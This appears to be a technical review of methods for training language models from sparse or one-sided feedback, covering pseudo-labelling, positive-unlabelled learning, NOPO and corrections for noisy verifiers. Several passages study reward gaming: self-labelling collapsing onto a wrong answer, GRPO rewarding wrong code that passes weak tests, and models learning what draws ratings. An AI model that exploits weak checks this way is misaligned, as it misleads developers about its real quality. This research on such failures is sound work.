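The table applies the five choices to the four-output example, in which A lost, B won and nobody judged C or D. It gives the probability each output would have after training if training could set the probabilities freely. The anchor row uses PMPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.25$. In the other rows, training imitates every output that counts as winning, in proportion to its original probability.

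| Treatment of C and D | Assumption | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Labelled outputs represent the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count as losing | Nearly all unlabelled outputs are bad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitate | Unlabelled outputs are better than the model's own | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Anchor to the reference | Old behaviour is worth keeping unless labels count against it | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
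| Guess that C won and D lost | The guesses are mostly right | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Discarding C and D still changes how likely the model is to produce them. Imitation removes them from the model's outputs, while a plain penalty on A makes them more likely. Discarding them also assumes that users rate a representative sample of replies, which they may not do.

Counting unlabelled outputs as losing makes sense when the lack of a label suggests that the output was bad, as when a user sees a suggested edit and keeps typing. In chat, it would penalise many good replies. If 60% of 1,000 replies are good and users rate 60 at random, about 564 of the 940 unrated replies would be good but counted as losing. Positive-unlabelled learning tries to correct for this by estimating how many unlabelled outputs are good.

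Imitating unlabelled outputs can teach the model something if experts wrote them, but not if they are fresh samples from the model itself, because the updates from those samples cancel out on average.

Anchoring and imitation can involve the same calculation. For example, estimating PMPO's KL penalty from a sample of the reference model's outputs amounts to imitating the whole sample, good and bad. As an anchor, the penalty only balances the terms for labelled outputs. It scales the probabilities of all unlabelled outputs by the same factor, so favouring C over D requires a guess about which is better.

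### An anchor made of unlabelled robot data

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested an anchor on a simple robotics task, stacking objects using camera images. Their dataset held 140,000 episodes, or attempts, from an earlier reinforcement learning run. They trained a value function, a network that predicts future reward, and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as winning if it rated them above expectation and losing otherwise. The anchor used all 140,000 episodes.

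| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Imitation of winning actions | 27 |
| Imitation of all episodes and of winning actions | 26 |
| Penalty on losing actions, plus anchor | 77 |
| All three terms | 93 |

When the model was trained to imitate everything, it copied the bad attempts along with the good ones. The winning labels alone added little because the first 40,000 episodes contained few good actions. Adding the penalty to the anchor tripled the reward, since the model learned from the labels what to avoid and the anchor preserved the rest of its behaviour.

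This is weak evidence about language models. The experiment was in a different field, and its value function had learned from all 140,000 episodes, so the labels already carried information from the supposedly unlabelled ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong and that it may be smaller in more natural settings. They didn't test an anchor built from only the 40,000 labelled episodes, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the extra 100,000 episodes and how much came from having an anchor at all. They also didn't test counting the unlabelled episodes as losing.

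### Guessing labels from chat feedback

Shi and colleagues proposed JUICER, a method that guesses missing labels and also repairs bad replies. They used FITS, a dataset of about 39,000 chatbot replies that people had labelled as good or bad. To imitate sparse feedback, they hid the labels on 80% of the replies but kept all the users' next messages, which explained what was wrong whenever a reply was bad.

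The procedure starts by training two models on the labelled fifth. A satisfaction classifier uses the conversation, the reply and the user's next message to predict whether the reply was good. A reply corrector uses the user's complaint to turn a bad reply into a better one. It learned from 1,376 corrections written by people and from cases where the chatbot followed a bad reply with a good one.

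The classifier then labelled the remaining 80% of the replies. For each bad reply, the corrector wrote 60 candidate replacements, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest. Shi and colleagues kept the roughly 62% of cases in which the complaint seemed specific enough to act on, which would exclude complaints like "You are talking nonsense!" They fine-tuned BlenderBot 2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the good replies and the rewritten ones. A second version also used the bad replies, through an extra output layer that steers the model away from tokens typical of them.

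Crowdworkers then talked to the resulting models and rated them:

| Training | Good replies (%) | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 3.09 |
| Human corrections from the labelled 20% | 39.4 | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9 | 3.06 |
| JUICER, also using bad replies | 45.5 | 3.34 |
| Best earlier method, with all labels | 47.0 | 3.38 |

JUICER improved on human corrections alone by 2.5 percentage points, and using bad replies added another 3.6. The version that used bad replies performed almost as well as a model that had every label, which suggests that the method recovered much of the information in the missing labels.

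Most of the first gain seems to come from rewriting. When Shi and colleagues added the replies that the classifier predicted were good, without the rewritten ones, word overlap with human-written replies hardly changed. On the three evaluation sets it was 15.7, 15.8 and 17.9, compared with 16.2, 15.6 and 17.9 for human corrections alone. With the rewritten replies it rose to 16.7, 16.2 and 18.5. The model learns little from a reply it already produced, but a rewritten reply contains information from the user's complaint.

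The classifier's task was also unusually easy. In FITS, people had to explain every bad reply, so the user's next message made the label easy to predict. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good replies and on bad ones) was about 95% with that message and 75% without it. On 923 replies from the real deployment of BlenderBot 3, where users could complain or move on, balanced accuracy was only 60%, and random guessing would give 50%.

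Using the same classifier to choose the rewritten replies adds another risk. It accepted at least one of the 60 candidates for 99.96% of the bad replies, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality. If a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of bad candidates, independently of one another, it will accept at least one candidate in 95% of sets of 60 that contain only bad ones.

### Splitting unlabelled outputs with a threshold

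SSPO, the method in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, scores an output without a separate classifier, using the model's own average log-likelihood per token multiplied by a constant. It estimates how the scores of winning and losing outputs are distributed from a small set of human preference pairs, then sets a threshold where the expected number of misclassifications is lowest. It pseudo-labels each unlabelled output as winning if it scores above the threshold and losing if it scores below. Training starts with only the human pairs and gradually shifts weight to the pseudo-labels.

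For an output with score $r$ and a threshold $\delta$, the push is proportional to

$$\sigma(-|r-\delta|)$$

This is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.12 two units away and 0.018 four units away, so the least certain guesses have the most influence. The paper's commentary describes the signal as strong for outputs far from the threshold, but under its formula the signal is weak there. BCO's push also fades for outputs on the correct side of its reference point, but BCO has real labels, whereas SSPO pushes hardest on the guesses most likely to be wrong.

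The main experiments used 1% or 10% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, together with 20,786 unlabelled answers from UltraChat, a supervised fine-tuning dataset. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. SPA is a competing method in which the model repeatedly generates new answers and labels them itself.

| Training | 611 pairs (1%) | 6,113 pairs (10%) |
|---|---|---|
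| DPO on the pairs | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SPA | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| DPO, plus imitation of all unlabelled answers | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SSPO beat SPA, the strongest of the main baselines, by 8.5 points with 1% of the pairs and by 10.9 with 10%. But adding plain imitation to DPO accounts for nearly all of this gain. Distinguishing between the unlabelled answers added only another 0.2 and 0.5 points, or about one point on win rates without the length adjustment. The benefit also varied between models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SSPO scored about the same as the best baseline at 1% (14.8 against 14.9) and four points higher at 10%.

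Imitation probably did so well because the UltraChat answers were mostly good. Unrated replies from a deployed chatbot would be a harder test, since they include the bad behaviour the developer wants to remove. Imitation should do much worse on them, and pseudo-labels, if accurate, would help more.

### How guesses reinforce their own errors

The effect of pseudo-label errors depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 40% of a model's replies are good, and a classifier labels them with 80% accuracy. In each round, the model learns to imitate the replies that the classifier marks as winning, then produces new replies.

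In the first case, the classifier makes its mistakes at random. Out of 1,000 replies, it accepts 320 of the 400 good ones and 120 of the 600 bad ones. It therefore classifies 800 replies correctly, and 73% of the replies it accepts are good. In the second case, it accepts every reply that sounds confident, which means all 400 good replies and 200 of the bad ones. It again classifies 800 replies correctly, but 67% of the replies it accepts are good.

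| Share of replies that are good (%) | Random errors | Errors on confident replies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| After one round | 73 | 67 |
| After two rounds | 91 | 67 |
| After three rounds | 98 | 67 |

Repeated rounds remove random errors, because a bad reply would have to be accepted by mistake every time, but they don't remove systematic errors. After one round, every reply sounds confident, so the classifier accepts them all. Its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 67%, yet a developer who relied on it would see a success rate of 100%. A new classifier trained on these pseudo-labels would learn that confident replies are always good.

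The problem is worse when a model supplies its own labels, because the labels then change as the model does. A common approach for maths problems without known answers is majority voting, where the model answers a problem several times and the most frequent answer counts as correct. In the four-output example, the most frequent answer is A, which is wrong. With A as the pseudo-label, the average update moves the logits of A, B, C and D by

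$$+0.24,\quad -0.12,\quad -0.08,\quad -0.04$$

times the step size. With a step size of 1, A rises from 0.40 to 0.48 and the correct answer B falls from 0.30 to 0.25. A is now more likely to win the next vote. If this continues, all the samples eventually agree on the wrong answer, which earns the maximum reward.

### Guessed answers alongside verified ones

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few problems with known answers can prevent this. A verifier scores the model's answers to those problems, and majority voting supplies the labels for the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

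| Training | Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Majority voting | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2 |
| Verifier | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Verifier and majority voting | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2 |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6 |
| Verifier | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1 |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6 |
| Verifier | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5 |

Adding 3,000 problems with majority-vote labels to the 1,000 labelled ones brought no improvement. TraPO gained 3.2 points from the same problems by selecting which of those labels to use. Real labels for all 3,000 would have gained 3.7 points.

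The evidence is weaker for the claim that TraPO matches full supervision with a tenth of the labels. The two averages differ by only 0.1 points, and TraPO scored lower on AIME 2024 and AMC, although the abstract describes it as ahead on all benchmarks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn more from several passes over a small dataset than from fewer passes over a large one, which may have favoured TraPO.

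The increase from 19.0% to 38.2% without any labels is poor evidence that the guessed answers were right, because the same model also improves when trained with random rewards.

TraPO selects unlabelled problems by comparing how the model's results on them change during training with how its results on labelled problems change. In each pass over the data, it records the share of the model's eight answers to each problem that are correct, or, if the problem is unlabelled, the share that agree with the majority. It keeps the unlabelled problems whose records are most similar to the average record for labelled ones, as measured by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two sequences and ignores their overall size.

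This measure can give a high score to a problem that the model consistently gets wrong. Suppose the pass rate on the labelled problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An unlabelled problem on which all eight answers agree from the start, rightly or wrongly, then has a similarity of 0.91, far above TraPO's threshold of 0.4. Still, the measure was useful on average. In tests by Yang and colleagues, accuracy was over 40% higher on the tenth of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity than on the tenth with the lowest.

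### Safeguards that researchers have measured

Selecting pseudo-labels has the best evidence so far. Yang and colleagues found that TraPO's selection beat using every majority vote by 3.4 points, and also beat choosing problems at random. Results were best with about 30% of the unlabelled problems, because adding more brought in too many wrong labels. Selection mattered even more when the unlabelled problems came from subjects other than maths. Training on 1,000 labelled maths problems alone gave 39.4% accuracy in maths. Adding 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects lowered this to 35.2% with majority voting but raised it to 41.0% with TraPO.

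Delaying the use of pseudo-labels also helps. TraPO trains only on labelled problems for the first eight passes, and shorter warm-ups made the pseudo-labels unstable. SSPO's gradual shift towards unlabelled data had a smaller effect. With 10% of the pairs, Mistral's win rate was 30.0% using the gradual shift, compared with 29.3% and 27.5% using two fixed weights.

SSPO must also assume what share of the unlabelled outputs would win, and a bad assumption can cancel its benefit. The default of one half worked best. Assuming 10% or 90% lowered the win rate from 30.0% to about 25.6%, four points below the win rate from imitating everything. The UltraChat answers had no labels to check the assumption against, and a developer with unrated user conversations would have the same problem.

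A small amount of verified data can prevent collapse, at least when combined with selection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed within tens of updates when trained without labels, but kept improving when trained with TraPO, much as it did with full supervision. Yang and colleagues caution that labelled data guide the selection well only if training on them improves the model.

Stricter selection can discard good data. In *GeoMin*, a follow-up to TraPO by much of the same team, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that TraPO uses only about 12.3% of the unlabelled problems whose majority answer is reliable. A problem's results often fluctuate during training, which can lead TraPO to reject a correct label. GeoMin instead uses the network's internal activations at the end of each answer. It learns from labelled problems how these differ between right and wrong answers, then keeps an unlabelled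 problem if the activations for its majority answers resemble those for right answers and the activations for its minority answers resemble those for wrong ones. With 10% of the data labelled, it improved on the strongest baseline by 4.1 points in maths and 1.7 in other subjects. It still takes its labels from the majority vote, so it can leave out a problem with a wrong majority answer but can't correct the label.

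Getting the labels from a different model also interrupts the feedback loop. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses a judge model to score the reasoning in unlabelled answers, and combines these scores with a verifier's rewards on labelled ones. The paper reports absolute gains of 5–10% on several reasoning tasks and finds that the verified rewards make training on the judge's scores more stable. An outside judge doesn't become more confident as the trained model does, but it can still make systematic errors, like the classifier that accepted every confident reply.

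Developers can also choose which outputs to have labelled. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a method that picks the most valuable unlabelled problems for annotation and uses pseudo-labels for the others. Real labels are most useful on problems where the model is confidently wrong, but developers can't identify those problems from the model's confidence.

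## When only one of the two labels can be trusted

One-sided feedback gives reliable labels for only winning outputs or only losing ones. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still have bugs. A user who clicks "like" approved of the reply, but a user who clicks nothing may have approved of it too. In both cases a developer can train on the trusted label and treat all other outputs as unlabelled. The best method depends on whether the trusted label marks winning or losing outputs.

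### Which label to trust

| Feedback | Trusted label | Weakness of the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Losing | The tests cover only some inputs |
| Checks of format or constraints | Losing | An answer can obey the rules and still be wrong |
| Likes, copies and shares | Winning | Satisfied users often do nothing |
| Exact-match checkers in maths | Winning | A right answer in another format fails |

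Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copied reply as one that the user both liked and acted on. If nobody copied a reply, users may not have liked it, or they may have liked it without acting on it.

The last row shows that automatic verifiers don't all err in the same direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of one maths dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. A checker may, for example, reject 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. A method that trusts rejections would penalise these correct answers.

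Even unit tests can contain their authors' mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites documented cases of wrong tests in MBPP+, a widely used extension of a set of short Python tasks.

### Learning from wins and unlabelled outputs

Suppose users have liked 100 replies and left 900 without feedback, and 40% of those 900 are good. Counting all 900 as losing would mislabel 360 good replies. Positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a classifier on such data without identifying which unlabelled examples are good.

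Let $g$ be the share of unlabelled outputs that are good. For each output, let $\ell^+$ be the classifier's loss if the output counts as winning and $\ell^-$ its loss if the output counts as losing. The unlabelled outputs are a mixture of good and bad ones, so their average $\ell^-$ is $g$ times the average for good outputs plus $1-g$ times the average for bad ones. Rearranging gives the error on bad outputs that nobody has labelled:

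$$(1-g)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{losing}}[\ell^-] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell^-] - g\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{winning}}[\ell^-]$$

Adding $g\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{winning}}[\ell^+]$, the error on good outputs, gives the total error. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) credits this estimator to work by du Plessis and colleagues from 2014 and 2015.

Suppose the classifier marks 90 of the 100 liked replies as winning, and 400 of the 900 unlabelled ones. If 360 of the unlabelled replies are good and the classifier also marks 90% of those as winning, it gets 324 right and misses 36. The other 76 unlabelled replies marked as winning must be bad. The estimated error on the unlabelled replies is therefore 112 out of 900, or about 12%, calculated without any replies labelled as bad.

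The estimate can turn negative if the classifier is flexible enough to memorise its data. Suppose it marks all 100 liked replies as winning and all 900 others as losing. The average $\ell^-$ is then 0 on the unlabelled replies and 1 on the liked ones, so the formula gives an error of −40%. The true error on the 900 is 40%, because the classifier misses all 360 good replies. Training would favour this useless classifier over the previous one. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely.

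Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, use the fact that the error on bad outputs can't be below zero:

$$g\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{winning}}[\ell^+] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[\ell^-] - g\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{winning}}[\ell^-]\Big)$$

During training, they compute the difference on each small batch. If it falls too far below zero, they take a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorisation. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

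They tested the correction by training a small neural network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The network trained with the uncorrected estimator was at first more accurate on new digits than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but it ended up less accurate. The network trained with the correction ended up more accurate than both.

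Unlabelled outputs can therefore replace a modest number of losing labels. Kiryo and colleagues quote a condition under which positive-unlabelled learning is likely to beat ordinary training, provided the model isn't too flexible. Under this condition, with 100 likes and $g = 0.4$, the 900 unlabelled replies are worth about 66 replies labelled as losing.

The method needs the value of $g$ and is sensitive to small errors in it. In the example, assuming 50% instead of 40% changes the estimated share of wrongly accepted replies from 8.4% to slightly below zero. Kiryo and colleagues treat $g$ as known, but it can be estimated from the same data. The liked replies must also be a fair sample of all good replies. Wang and colleagues point out that users copy useful answers to factual questions but rarely copy replies in open conversation, even when they are satisfied.

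Later papers report other weaknesses. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* argues that both estimators penalise bad examples too little. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses data in which one class is much rarer and some good examples are hard to tell from bad ones.

A classifier trained this way can serve as a reward model or supply pseudo-labels. The formula also works directly on a language model if the scaled log ratio $\beta\rho(y)$ is the classifier's score, as in BCO without its shift. With the logistic loss, the uncorrected estimator simplifies to

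$$-g\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{winning}}[\rho(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\log(1+e^{\beta\rho(y)})\big]$$

Apart from a constant factor, the second term is the NPO loss applied to every unlabelled output, good or bad. The first term offsets this by raising the probability of winning outputs with a push that never weakens, which is also why the whole expression has no lower bound. This algebra doesn't show that the loss would train a language model well.

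### NOPO: trusting only rejections

Swapping the two labels does not give a sound method for unit tests, because the formula would then require the rejected programs to be a fair sample of all bad programs. They are not a fair sample, since they leave out the bad programs whose bugs the tests don't detect.

Negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), by Xu and colleagues, avoids estimating anything about accepted answers. For each prompt, the current model writes $G$ answers, and the verifier accepts $c$ of them. NOPO applies the NPO loss, which penalises an output relative to the reference model, to the rejected answers only:

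$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{c}{G}\Big)^{\gamma}\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{rejected}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)\Big]$$

By default, $\gamma = 1$, so the weight on a group of answers is simply the share that the verifier accepted. With $G = 16$, the total weight on rejected answers changes as follows:

| Accepted answers | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
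| Without the group weight | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NOPO | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without the group weight, prompts where every answer failed have the most influence. NOPO skips these prompts because penalties alone could push the model into new failures. If some answers passed, the model has at least produced alternatives that might be right.

Xu and colleagues tested the group weight by training Qwen3-8B with and without it. Average pass@16 over five benchmarks was 44.9% before training, 49.4% with the NPO loss alone and 52.1% with NOPO, which adds the weight. Heckel and colleagues, however, found that ignoring prompts with only failures made results worse on arithmetic puzzles. The two results don't directly conflict, because Heckel and colleagues used an exact verifier and also rewarded successes. Still, skipping such prompts may not always be best.

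The next table shows how reliable the verifiers were on answers Qwen3-4B gave before training, and the model's pass@16 after training with GRPO or NOPO. TACO, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests contain programming problems, ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, and OlympiadBench contains competition maths.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Accepted answers that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | GRPO | NOPO |
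|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 64.5 | 87.9 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24.0 | 89.2 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20.7 | 91.3 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Constraint checks | 73.0 | 34.8 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | The model itself | 46.3 | 12.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Most programs that pass the TACO tests are wrong, even though the tests reject nearly nine in ten wrong programs, because the model rarely solves these problems. The figures imply that about 62 of every 1,000 programs are right and 938 are wrong. All 62 right programs pass, but so do 12.1% of the wrong ones, or about 113.

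NOPO's results were weak on OlympiadBench, where the model that wrote an answer also checked it for errors and was told to accept it when in doubt. Qwen3-4B found 12.5% of its wrong answers and Qwen3-8B found 8.8%, so NOPO had few failures to learn from. It beat GRPO by 0.9 points with Qwen3-4B and trailed it by 0.5 points with Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the low share of errors found, which is plausible. But both weak results come from one benchmark, the only one with a model as verifier, so the subject or the type of verifier could also be responsible.

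### One answer or many

On CodeContests, NOPO's advantage depends on how many answers someone can draw from the model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, judged by the full set of tests:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 37.0 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

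GRPO is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, because it is right about 37% of the time, compared with 27% for NOPO. The two do equally well with four answers, and NOPO does better with eight or more. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was 25.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 26.0%.

More attempts help only if somebody can recognise a correct one, and NOPO is meant for tasks that have no complete verifier. A user could run the public tests and keep a program that passes, but after NOPO training, 16.6% of the accepted programs on CodeContests were still wrong. The share is probably higher on hard problems, for the same reason as on TACO. NOPO therefore suits a developer who can check candidates thoroughly after training, for instance by having an expert review a few.

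The wider range of solved problems does seem real. With 512 attempts at each of the 239 CodeContests problems, the NOPO model solved 40 that the original model didn't and failed on only two that the original solved. Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems here, although training used only the public tests. To avoid this overlap, they also tested the CodeContests-trained models on three other programming benchmarks. Average pass@16 was 29.5% with NOPO, 27.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training.

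The method still needs early stopping, because long training with mostly negative updates could make the entropy grow out of control. Xu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint from before this happened. They also tested only Qwen3 models.

### Do wrong acceptances explain the difference?

Xu and colleagues argue that GRPO does worse because it rewards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. One measurement on CodeContests supports this explanation. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose under GRPO but fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO.

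But refusing to reward accepted answers gives less protection than it seems to. On fresh samples, penalising rejected answers has the same average direction as rewarding accepted ones, just as it does with an exact verifier. Suppose the right answer in the four-output example is B, but the tests also accept C. Either method then moves the logits of A, B, C and D in the proportions

$$-0.20,\quad +0.15,\quad +0.10,\quad -0.05$$

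C gains probability even though NOPO never rewards it. The group weight changes the size of this average step but not its direction. NOPO's lead when many attempts are allowed may therefore come mainly from keeping the answers varied, as negative-only reinforcement kept them varied with an exact verifier. GRPO's high pass@1 also suggests that wrong acceptances did it limited harm.

Zhang tested for this harm by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and preregistered the main analyses. On new tasks, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

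Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original, weaker tests but failed the extra ones, and about 48% of the reward for them went to code that was actually wrong. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they didn't become more common during training. The experiment covers only small models and short training, so it can't rule out that larger models would learn to exploit weak tests. It does show that a verifier can accept many wrong answers without much effect on what the model learns.

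### Estimating the verifier's errors

Other researchers keep both labels and try to correct for the verifier's mistakes. Whether this is necessary depends partly on how bad the verifier is. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors, and summarise its quality as

$$J = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

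If $J$ is above zero, errors slow training but don't change where it ends, whereas below zero the model gets steadily worse. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial errors, the switch between these two outcomes occurred at zero.

The figures from Xu and colleagues imply a $J$ of about 0.88 for TACO, 0.35 for ZebraLogic and 0.12 for OlympiadBench. So the TACO tests are good training signals even though most programs that pass them are wrong. A smaller share of the answers that OlympiadBench's verifier accepts are wrong, but the verifier is barely better than chance.

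El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reach a less optimistic conclusion because they include a KL penalty. Errors weaken the pull of the reward but not that of the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy. Like Cai and colleagues, they replace the observed reward $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho_1$ the share of right answers it rejects. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. The average is then exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

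This correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because standardising the rewards within each group cancels any such rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The verifier's error rates were estimated on a fifth of the training data, using known right answers and deliberately corrupted ones. With a reward model as the verifier, correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2% under Dr. GRPO. Gains on programming problems were at most 1.5 points.

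These Dr. GRPO gains may not require knowing the error rates. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every reward difference by the same number (1.70 in the GSM8K example). This is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. A run that changes those two settings without using error estimates would be a useful control.

Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction, which needs only $\rho_1$, the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$. The average weight is therefore zero for right answers and negative for wrong ones. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the weights are 0 and −1, which is negative-only reinforcement. Weighted-REINFORCE's ratio of 10 corresponds to a verifier that rejects about 9% of right answers.

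To estimate $\rho_1$ during training, they sent a random sample of rejected answers to a small judge model and counted how many it accepted. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" means that the judge's decisions changed the labels but not the weights.

| Model | Rule-based checker | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
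| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the plain checker's results by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Relabelling alone lowered accuracy on three of the four models, so much of the gain may come from putting more weight on losing answers, whatever the true error rate. Wrong estimates of $\rho_1$ did little harm to the forward correction, but the other correction did worse when the estimated rates were too high.

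All these corrections assume that errors occur at random. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, in that case, the uncorrected reward already points in the right direction on average. Systematic errors are harder to correct, because a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time, and a single overall error rate can't identify that program. Still, the forward correction helped when Cai and colleagues made the errors depend on the format of the answer. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 31.9%, while uncorrected training lowered it to 17.6%.

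Xu and colleagues object that estimating error rates requires true labels. This applies mainly to $\rho_0$, which the forward correction doesn't use, and for sound unit tests $\rho_1$ is zero and needs no estimation. They also object that the rate of wrong acceptances rises as the model learns to satisfy partial checks, but this depends on the setting. They saw such a rise under GRPO on CodeContests, while in Zhang's experiments wrong acceptances stayed level in two model families and declined in a third.

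Zhang's audit measures errors for each problem instead of overall. Before training, it samples 16 answers per problem from the model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extra tests. These counts predicted on which problems training would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the audit needs the extra tests, and a developer who has them can simply train on them.

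## When missing labels depend on the output or the user

Users of a chat product choose which replies to rate. If that choice depends on how they feel about a reply, the labels misrepresent the replies as a whole, even when every rating is sincere. A model trained on the labels may then learn what prompts people to rate a reply instead of what serves them well.

### Three ways for labels to be missing

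Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Labels are missing completely at random if every reply has the same chance of getting one, as when the product asks a random 2% of users for a rating and they all answer. Labels are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the developer has recorded, such as the topic of the prompt. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the unseen label itself, as when displeased users are more likely to rate a reply than pleased ones.

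The table shows how each case can affect the same 1,000 replies, 700 of which please the user. In the middle row, 500 replies are about coding, and 300 of those please the user, as do 400 of the other 500.

| Labels are missing | Who labels | Likes | Dislikes | Apparent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 2% of all users | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Depending on the topic | 10% of users with coding questions, 2% of others | 38 | 22 | 63% |
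| Depending on the opinion | 1% of pleased users, 5% of displeased ones | 7 | 15 | 32% |

The standard correction is to divide each labelled output's contribution by its propensity, which is its chance of getting a label. If $e_i$ is the propensity of output $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss, the corrected average over $N$ outputs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}} \frac{\ell_i}{e_i}$$

An output with a 1% chance of being labelled gets a weight of 100 when it is labelled, so its average weight is 1. The correction fails for outputs that nobody would ever label, because there are no labelled examples of them to weight.

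When propensity depends on the topic, the developer can calculate it from the data. Of the 500 coding replies, 50 have a label, as do 10 of the 500 others. Weighting the coding labels by 10 and the other labels by 50 then recovers the 700 pleasing replies. When propensity depends on the user's opinion, weighting likes by 100 and dislikes by 20 would also recover the 700, but the developer can't calculate these weights from the labels. The same 7 likes and 15 dislikes would appear if only 318 replies had pleased users and all users clicked 2.2% of the time. Any number of pleasing replies from 7 to 985 fits the data.

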